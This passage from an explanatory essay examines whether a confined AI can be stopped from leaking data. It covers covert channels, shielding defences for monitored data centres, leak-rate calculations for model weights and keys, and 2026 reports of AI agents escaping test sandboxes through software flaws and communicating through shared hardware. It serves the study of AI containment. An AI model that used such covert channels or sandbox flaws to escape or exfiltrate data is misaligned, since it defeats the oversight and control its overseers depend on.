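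This is good evidence that a designer's list of sensors can be incomplete, but weaker evidence about programs on ordinary computers. The experimenters deliberately removed the restrictions that engineers normally place on circuits, and they could rewire the transistors thousands of times and keep whatever worked. A program on a standard processor can't rearrange the transistors, and digital circuits ignore small disturbances by treating every voltage as either 0 or 1.

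Bird and Layzell also argue that a simulated circuit could not have developed such a sensor, since the programmer of a simulation decides in advance how everything in it can interact. This supports davidad, because a program is in the same position as the simulated circuit as long as the computer runs it correctly. The evolved radio shows what may happen when physical effects the designer has not considered can influence the result.

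### Whether anyone can list every channel

A 2026 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, disagrees with Lampson about how complete a list of channels can be. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a future AI treaty under which inspectors monitor a data centre that belongs to a country they don't trust. The monitoring works only if almost all communication passes through the monitored cables. The report states that the number of independent physical channels is finite and that defenders can cover them all, and calls this "a strong claim".

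Shannon's formula implies that a defender can limit a hidden transmitter without knowing how it works, provided that shielding weakens its signal enough and added noise drowns out the rest. To keep a one-gigahertz channel below 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be more than about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal. According to the report, tests of some existing enclosures found that they weakened signals by much more than this factor over a wide range of radio frequencies. The parts for a full set of defences are estimated to cost less than 1 per cent of the price of the computers. As with masked chips, the protection depends on how accurately the leakage has been modelled.

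Lampson and MIRI may both be right, because they count different things. Lampson counts the many ways one program can influence another through an operating system. MIRI counts the few physical media that could carry a signal out of a room, and one barrier can block every mechanism that uses the same medium. Bird and Layzell did not foresee that their circuits would receive radio signals, but a metal enclosure around the experiment would probably have kept the signals out.

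The report's conclusion does not carry over directly to a confined AI. It rests on three weeks of research and allows for leaks of several thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years to leak, which is slow enough for the treaty. But that rate is 50 times what the Orange Book counted as high, and a 128-bit key would leak in less than a thirtieth of a second. The plan also relies on deterrence, since a country loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once. Deterrence may not work on a program that needs to send only one message.

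Physical barriers also leave the permitted connections open, and the software guarding those connections can have flaws. AI agents reportedly got out of their test environments in 2026. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes software flaws and a late patch at OpenAI, while a company statement quoted by ReversingLabs describes basic security weaknesses in Anthropic's cases. In a separate OpenAI test, agents in isolated environments communicated through shared hardware when the testers asked them to, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents* (2026).

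Neither case required recovering a signal from below the noise floor. In one, flawed software accepted a request it should have refused, which did not involve noise. In the other, the agents that shared hardware may have had to cope with noise, but if one could read another's messages, the signal was by definition above the noise floor for the time available. Researchers had already shown that separate environments on one machine can communicate this way, so the channel was not a new discovery.

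The incidents support only limited conclusions. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) note in *Benchmark Contamination* that OpenAI's best-known case, from July 2026, was a single event in a test with deliberately relaxed safety settings. They conclude that it proves isolation can fail against a capable system, but not how often this happens or what the system intended.

Greater intelligence helps more with finding software flaws than with overcoming noise. A program's code determines whether it has a flaw, just as a product of two primes determines its factors, so finding the flaw is a matter of searching and testing. The security company Trail of Bits concluded from a test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, cannot contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills. The tester explained that such a machine exposes too much software to attack.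 Schneier (2026) endorses the conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

A limit that depends on software can therefore fail all at once. Suppose a program restricts a connection of 10 gigabits per second to 1 bit per second. At that rate, a terabyte takes 250,000 years to send. If an agent finds a flaw that switches the restriction off, the same terabyte takes about 13 minutes. A physical link that cannot carry more than 1 bit per second has no such flaw, although it does not limit channels that the designer missed.
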